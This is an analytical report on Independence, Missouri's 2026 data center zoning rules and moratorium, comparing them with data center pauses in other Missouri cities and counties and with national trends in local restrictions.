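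Whether a data center counts as major depends on how the city measures its load. A company could put four 4.9-megawatt buildings on one site, for a total of 19.6 megawatts, and argue that none of them was major. Counting the load of the whole site would prevent this. The city would also need to count later expansions, or a company could open at 4 megawatts and double in size without a vote.

### Distance and notice

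Ledonne reported that the August draft would have kept large data centers at least 500 feet from homes, schools, parks, playgrounds, daycares, nursing homes, hospitals and places of worship. It described large data centers as those "often referred to as hyperscale". A 17.5-megawatt project counts as major under the October rules but isn't hyperscale in the usual sense, so the 500-foot minimum might not have applied to it.

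If the council did adopt the 500-foot distance, and it is one of the use standards that the City of Independence can't waive, a company planning a building 480 feet from a house would have to move the building or persuade the council to amend the code.

The notice rule would have reached far more people than the old 185-foot radius. The land within 185 feet of a square 20-acre lot covers about 18 acres, while the land within a mile covers about 2,460 acres, more than 130 times as much.

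If a quarter of that land had houses on it, at three per acre, the company would need to send about 1,850 letters. Even at $2 each, they would cost less than $4,000, which is trivial for a company building a data center. Residents would also get the notice before a neighborhood meeting, giving them more time to gather evidence for the planning commission's hearing.

### Noise, lighting and water

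Some residents pointed out in July that noise limits are only useful if the city can check them. Cooling fans run day and night and often produce a low hum. Noise limits are usually set in A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. A data center could therefore meet an ordinary limit and still bother people trying to sleep nearby. An inspector would need the right equipment and would have to take readings at night, when other noise is lowest.

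Lighting is easier to deal with before construction. A developer can submit a photometric plan, which maps how much light will fall on each part of the site and its edges. The city can then require shields or different fixtures.

The cooling provision may have been only a recommendation, since Ledonne wrote that facilities "should" use a closed-loop system. Closed loops use less water than evaporative cooling but usually more electricity, which is scarcer than water in Independence. If avoiding evaporation raised a 17.5-megawatt data center's electricity use by 5 percent, IPL would need to supply almost another megawatt, enough for about 440 homes. A limit on daily water use would protect the city's supply while letting a company choose the best cooling system for its site.

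### Benefits and removal costs

The August draft would have required a community benefit agreement from any data center company that received local, state or federal incentives. The agreement would have covered workforce development, local hiring goals, partnerships with schools and contributions to public infrastructure. The requirement addressed a weakness in the Nebius deal, whose community benefits plan wasn't binding.

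The requirement could apply even to companies that ask the city for nothing, because Missouri exempts qualifying data centers from state sales tax. But an agreement guarantees little unless it contains firm commitments and requires the company to pay if it misses them. A company that promises only to aim for 40 percent local hiring can hire 10 percent locally without breaking the agreement.

The financial guarantee in the July draft addressed the risk that a company would go bankrupt and abandon its building, in which case the city might have to pay to remove generators, fuel tanks and batteries. A bond or a bank's letter of credit would give the city money that didn't depend on the company's finances. The amount should cover the full cost of removal, without subtracting the resale value of the equipment, which might be worth little by the time a data center failed. The guarantee wouldn't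 pay for electricity that IPL had bought for the company, so the utility would need separate protection.

### Battery storage

Amendment 80 also dealt with the safety of battery storage and whether it suited the surrounding land. The five-megawatt threshold in the news report applies to data centers. Any threshold at which a battery project needs the council's approval is unconfirmed.

Data centers contain batteries too, which keep the computers running until the generators start. A 17.5-megawatt facility with enough batteries for 10 minutes at full load would store about 2.9 megawatt-hours. The fire risk from lithium-ion cells doesn't depend on whether they supply the grid or one building, so safety rules should cover both. But requiring a separate land-use approval for backup batteries would make little sense if the council had already considered them as part of the data center.

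### Two imaginary projects

Suppose two companies apply on January 4, 2027, the first working day after the moratorium is due to end. One wants to build a 17.5-megawatt data center on a square 20-acre lot, and the other plans an 800-megawatt campus on a square 400-acre site. Both own land with the right industrial zoning.

Before July, neither company would have needed a zoning vote. The table shows what the new rules add and what the drafts would have added if the council kept those provisions.

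| Requirement | Status | 17.5 megawatts, 20 acres | 800 megawatts, 400 acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council approval | Adopted | Yes, 3.5 times the threshold | Yes, 160 times the threshold |
| 500-foot distance | August draft | Only if the project counts as "large" | Yes |
| Closed-loop cooling | August draft | Yes, if mandatory | Yes, if mandatory |
| Notice within 1 mile | August draft | About 3.8 square miles | About 6.3 square miles |
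| Benefit agreement | August draft | Only with incentives | Only with incentives |
| Removal guarantee | July draft | Probably, depending on size tier | Yes |

The distance rule would have been much easier for the larger project to meet. Even if houses surrounded the 400-acre site, a 500-foot strip inside every edge would leave about 230 acres to build on. The City of Independence's *Data Center FAQs* listed up to 2.5 million square feet of buildings for Nebius, which would cover only about 57 acres if they all had one story. The same strip would leave no room to build on the 20-acre lot. A distance rule therefore favors large sites, although large data centers cause most of the concern.

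The requirement for council approval matters more than any of these standards. The city could already require technical studies, including flood studies and environmental impact assessments, under its review procedures. But if a by-right project met every standard, the city had little basis to refuse it, even if a study showed that it was a poor fit for the neighborhood. Now the council can use such a study to reject the project or require changes.

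This is a bigger change for the smaller company. A developer with an 800-megawatt campus would need a special power contract with the city and would probably want a tax break, so the council already had two ways to bargain with it. A 17.5-megawatt company might pay IPL's standard rates and ask for no tax break, so before July the council might never have voted on its project.

### What opponents got

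Zoning couldn't meet some of the opponents' demands, such as a referendum on a signed tax deal. The results on their other demands were mixed.

| Demand | Response in the August draft | Result by October 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt construction at Nebius | None | Not met, because the rules don't affect Nebius |
| End the zoning that allowed Nebius and would allow Patmos | Not reported | Met for new projects above 5 megawatts; Patmos depends on its legal status |
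| More protection for homes | 500-foot distance and one-mile notice | Partly met through council approval; distance and notice unconfirmed |
| Enforceable community benefits | Agreements for projects with incentives | Unconfirmed for new projects; not met for Nebius |
| Independent environmental and financial reviews of Nebius | None | Not met |
| More time to write the rules | Not applicable | Met, with a delay of 49 days |

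Requiring council approval gives future neighbors a real chance to stop a project, but it doesn't guarantee a particular distance between a data center and their homes. A later council that needed money could approve one close to homes if the code allowed it. A fixed distance would be more reliable, although a later council could also change it by ordinance.

### Whether the rules help with the power supply

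City manager Troy Anderson saw utilities as a harder problem than land use and told Ledonne that the city would watch them closely over "the next couple of years and in the next decade".

The October rules help only indirectly. They define a major data center by its megawatts, so anyone proposing one must tell the city how much power it needs. The council can then refuse a project that IPL can't supply. The City of Independence's *Planning & Zoning Application Guide* (2023) already listed "available and adequate" public facilities and services among its criteria for rezoning. But a company building by right on industrial land needed no rezoning, so it avoided that test.

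Zoning can't add electrical capacity, and these rules don't cover other industries. A factory drawing 20 megawatts would strain IPL's supply about as much as a data center drawing the same amount, but it could still be built by right if the zoning table allowed it.

IPL's contracts would do more to protect its customers. If a company reserved 17.5 megawatts but used only half, a minimum monthly payment would make it cover most of the cost of the unused power. At Patmos' estimate of about $1 million a month for full use, an 80 percent minimum would bring in $800,000 instead of $500,000.

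The order of decisions also matters. If the council approves the land use first, a company could have permission to build but no power. If IPL buys the power first, it could be left with a contract for a data center that the council rejects. Because the city controls both decisions, the council could approve a project on the condition that construction can't start until the company signs a power contract.

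### How the rules and the moratorium fit together

The council adopted the rules with 89 days left in the moratorium, which stayed in place. During those 89 days, the rules could affect only projects that had already applied and had no legal right to the old zoning.

After adopting the zoning rules, the City of Independence could use the remaining weeks of the moratorium to continue reviewing its building, fire and business regulations. Staff could also prepare application forms and decide which studies to require.

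When the moratorium ends, data centers above five megawatts will no longer be allowed by right. A company that applies on January 4, 2027, will probably need a planning commission hearing, which requires at least 15 days' notice and so couldn't take place before January 19. If the council votes 41 days after the hearing, as it did on the 2024 zoning amendment, it would vote around March 1.

A company could save time by meeting with neighbors in December. It would probably go before a six-member council, because Anderson recommended waiting until the April 6 election to fill Perkins's seat.

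## Other data center pauses in Missouri

Independence was one of several Missouri governments that stopped taking data center applications in 2026. *Missouri Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory, listed only three measures in the state as of April: an expired pause in Peculiar, an active one in St. Charles and a proposal in Jackson County. By mid-October, Jackson County, Independence and at least four other cities and counties had adopted pauses.

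### Jackson County

The Jackson County Legislature voted 8–0 on June 22, with one member excused, to stop processing applications for data centers and battery storage for 180 days, Ingram (2026) reported. Legislator Sean Smith had proposed a 120-day limit when he introduced the ordinance on April 6. He wanted time to write rules without missing projects that could benefit the county, according to hearing notes published by The Beacon, a local news site.

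The county's pause grew out of the fight over the Nebius campus. In a news release quoted by KSHB 41, Manny Abarca, who chairs the legislature, said residents at the town hall in Independence had made it clear they wanted their voices heard. The county's zoning rules apply only to unincorporated land, outside any city's limits, so the county had no power over the campus, and a company could still file in Independence for two weeks after the county acted.

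Cities can also annex land, which replaces the county's zoning with their own. Linn County, Iowa, adopted data center rules in February 2026 after Google approached it about a site. Google then said it wanted to build on land that Palo, a town of about 1,600 people, would annex, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns against lawmakers* (2026). Without its own pause, Independence could have received a similar request from a company with land just outside the city, though its council would have had to agree.

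Smith said the county knew of no pending applications and that this made it a good time to write rules, "when nobody's upset and it's not emotional" (Knute, in *Jackson County legislator introduces 120-day moratorium*). The county therefore had little reason to exempt any project, and the ordinance as introduced did not name any exempt projects. It covered rezonings, site plans and special use permits, according to GovTech's *County Near Kansas City Considers Data Center Zoning Change*.

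Legislators also wanted to give neighbors better notice. Knute said the existing notice radius was 250 feet. A speaker at the hearing objected that a 1,000-foot rule would reach only four people. Smith suggested doubling the radius or setting a minimum number of people to notify. The minimum would work better on farmland, where even a 500-foot radius may include no houses.

Gamboa (2026) reported in *Jackson County legislators push to establish new data center guardrails* that in early October, legislators were still pushing for new rules and asking residents for their views. The pause ends on December 19, counting from the vote. As of December 5, no new county rules or extension had been publicly reported.

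### St. Joseph

In St. Joseph, a city of about 70,000 north of Kansas City, Atmosphere Data Centers wanted to build a data center on Pickett Road, on land owned by Capstone Technology Campus. Capstone asked the city to annex the property on April 3 and filed an amended rezoning application on June 9 that added a second property, according to KQ2's *City seeking answers about proposed Pickett Road data center project*. The city said nobody had requested or offered a tax abatement.

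At a work session on July 13, St. Joseph officials agreed to stop taking data center applications until the city had updated its zoning code. A week later, the council adopted an emergency ordinance 8–0, after Gary Wilkinson moved to set a 12-month limit (KQ2's *St. Joseph City Council approves data center pause, delays Benton parking ordinance*). Many residents had asked for 18 months. Conni Muff, a member of a group opposed to data centers, said officials had at first discussed six months and that she was "overjoyed" with 12 (KQ2's *St. Joseph City Council approves year-long pause on new data centers*, 2026).

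The city then made slow progress. In August the council voted 6–3 against creating a citizens' advisory committee. Opponents argued that existing committees already did that work (Ghosh, in *St. Joseph City Council rejects proposed data center community advisory committee*). City staff recommended paying GBA Inc. up to $42,440 to study power, water, land use and costs and propose zoning changes. Another $10,750 would go to Renew Missouri Advocates for outreach and legal work (Bracy, 2026, in *St. Joseph City Council to vote on data center study contracts*).

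On October 12 the council postponed both contracts because of questions about whether the consultants did business with data centers. GBA, one of the consultants, advertises planning, design and construction services for data centers on its website. The council amended GBA's contract so that its guidelines would "protect St. Joseph residents and their property" (Bracy, 2026, *St. Joseph City Council to consider rezoning properties, data center ordinances*). The new wording doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Barring GBA from working for developers in St. Joseph for a few years would do more, and the city would still have a consultant who understands data centers.

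The council planned to vote on the contracts on October 26, 98 days into the pause, but the result is unconfirmed.

In September, the city said it had no data center applications submitted or awaiting action (Rainwater, 2026, *City to hear ordinances to hire data center consultants*), so Capstone had probably withdrawn its June application. It could presumably file again when the pause ends in July 2027.

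### St. Charles

In August 2025, residents of St. Charles, a suburb of St. Louis, were angry about a proposed 440-acre data center because officials wouldn't name the company behind it. Reporters later tied the proposal to Google. The developer withdrew its zoning application before the council could vote on it. Grumke (2025) reported in *Outrage over secretive Missouri data center pushes city to ban new applications* that the council unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium on applications to build or expand data centers on August 22. Iowa Public Radio incorrectly dates that vote to August 2026.

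Opponents also worried that the city's code treated data centers as warehouses. City staff drafted an amendment that defined data centers separately and left them off the lists of permitted and conditional uses. The planning commission tabled it, according to *Missouri Moratoria*, but the council later voted 7–1 for a permanent prohibition.

The draft applied only to data centers that were the primary use of a site, so a hospital could presumably still have kept its own server room. Independence could have written a similar ban just by deleting the row for data processing and hosting from its zoning table, because its code forbids any use the table doesn't list.

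### Peculiar

Peculiar, a small town south of Kansas City, paused data center applications a year before St. Charles did. Diode Ventures wanted to rezone land there for a 500-acre data center campus. On August 19, 2024, the aldermen voted unanimously to stop accepting, reviewing or permitting data center plans for 100 days to allow time for more research and possible zoning changes. The pause was due to end on November 27, but the aldermen could extend it (Bassett, in *Peculiar places 100-day moratorium on data centers*).

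In October, with more than a month of the pause left, the board unanimously rejected the rezoning Diode needed, so no extension was necessary. A trade publication's headline, listed among Iowa Public Radio's references, instead describes the decision as removing data centers from the town's ordinance and blocking a $1.5 billion project.

### Oak Grove

Oak Grove, in eastern Jackson County, had adopted a one-year moratorium by August 8, 2026, when Bradshaw reported it. No particular project appears to have prompted it. According to a news report quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Data Center Push Back* (2026), it followed the 180-day pauses in Independence and Jackson County.

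Those earlier pauses gave Oak Grove a reason to act. *Data Overload* (Boone, 2026) argues that a pause in one part of the Kansas City region shifts development to other parts, because companies can look at neighboring cities. A small city without data center rules might then receive an application it isn't ready to judge.

### The six pauses compared

| Place | Trigger | Adopted and length | Vote | Exemptions | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
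|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peculiar | Diode's 500-acre campus | August 2024, 100 days | Unanimous | None reported | Board blocked the project in October 2024 |
| St. Charles | 440-acre project later tied to Google | August 2025, one year | Unanimous | None reported; expansions covered | Developer withdrew; permanent prohibition, 7–1 |
| Jackson County | Public concern after the Nebius vote | June 22, 2026, 180 days | 8–0 | None by name in the original text | In force; no new rules reported |
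| Independence | Nebius, then calls for clearer zoning | July 6, 2026, 180 days | Unanimous | Nebius and all projects already submitted | In force; new zoning rules on October 5 |
| St. Joseph | Pickett Road proposal | July 20, 2026, 12 months | 8–0 | None reported | In force; consultants' hiring unconfirmed |
| Oak Grove | No particular project reported | By August 8, 2026, one year | Not reported | Not reported | In force; no new rules reported |

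Independence is the only one of the six that paused after approving its largest project. Peculiar, St. Charles and St. Joseph acted after a developer had proposed a project but before their councils had approved it. Jackson County and Oak Grove had no known applications when they acted.

The pauses did not defeat the projects in Peculiar and St. Charles. One developer withdrew before the local pause began, and the other lost a vote during the pause. Both needed zoning approval that the local government could refuse. Nebius did not need such approval because Independence had already zoned its land for industry and allowed data centers there by right.

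An earlier pause in Independence would therefore have helped opponents only if the council had used it to change the zoning. The pause would also have had to start before December 5, 2025, when Nebius bought its land and the city signed the power contracts. But the council was then working to bring Nebius in, so its unwillingness was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of time.

### Does a longer pause produce better rules?

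Residents usually ask for longer pauses, but the length doesn't seem to determine how quickly a council acts. Peculiar reached a decision in about nine weeks and Independence in 13. St. Charles still had no permanent rules after eight months, according to *Missouri Moratoria*. The comparison is a little unfair to St. Joseph, which had no data center zoning and chose to hire outside experts. It is also imperfect because refusing one rezoning is much easier than writing a code.

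A longer pause protects a city that falls behind on writing new rules. If Jackson County hasn't adopted its rules by December 19, it will have to extend its pause or accept applications under its old rules, while St. Joseph has until July to adopt its own.

In October, commissioners in Pettis County, in central Missouri, adopted a moratorium that lasts until the county has finished several studies, including one on economic development (Shiner (2026), in *Pettis County Commission places moratorium on data centers*). The pause can't end before the research does, but the county can delay applications indefinitely by not finishing the studies. Boone argued that developers can accept a defined pause with clear goals more easily than an open-ended one. Courts are also likely to be more patient with a fixed limit.

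### Rules or a ban

St. Charles and St. Joseph seem to disagree about what a city may do when its pause ends. St. Charles has prohibited data centers, while St. Joseph says local governments can't prohibit a lawful type of business and can only regulate where and how it operates.

St. Joseph's statement is the safer legal position, since a company has a better argument against a citywide ban than against a rule on noise or distance. But it is too broad as a description of zoning, because cities often leave particular industries out of their zoning tables. Courts usually uphold those choices if the city can give a reasonable public purpose. St. Charles could cite water and power as its purpose, and its ban would be easier to defend if it still allowed server rooms that support another business.

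Independence chose to require council approval for each data center above five megawatts. This gives a future council more freedom than the St. Charles ban to accept a good project, but that freedom is a weakness if residents don't trust the council. Under a ban, a developer also knows the answer before spending money on land and engineering, while under the Independence rules it may spend months on an application and still lose the vote.

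### The national scale

Local restrictions on data centers had become common across the United States by late 2026. The latest available counts are from August 10, when Stan (2026), in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*, reported that The Information had found more than 500 jurisdictions banning or restricting new data centers. Heatmap News counted more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states, nearly 190 of them adopted since June 1. These totals combine permanent bans with temporary pauses and milder limits, so they don't show how many places have banned data centers outright. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, cited Ballotpedia figures showing that by November 4 voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026 and favored tighter controls in 46. Kaminski (2026), in *Kansas livestock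 producers, Leavenworth County join movement to restrict data center development*, reported that four of the cities that voted for temporary bans in November were in neighboring Kansas. Ballot measures like these tend to occur where opponents are already organized, so the results probably overstate opposition elsewhere. But a Gallup poll that Stan cites found that 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their area.
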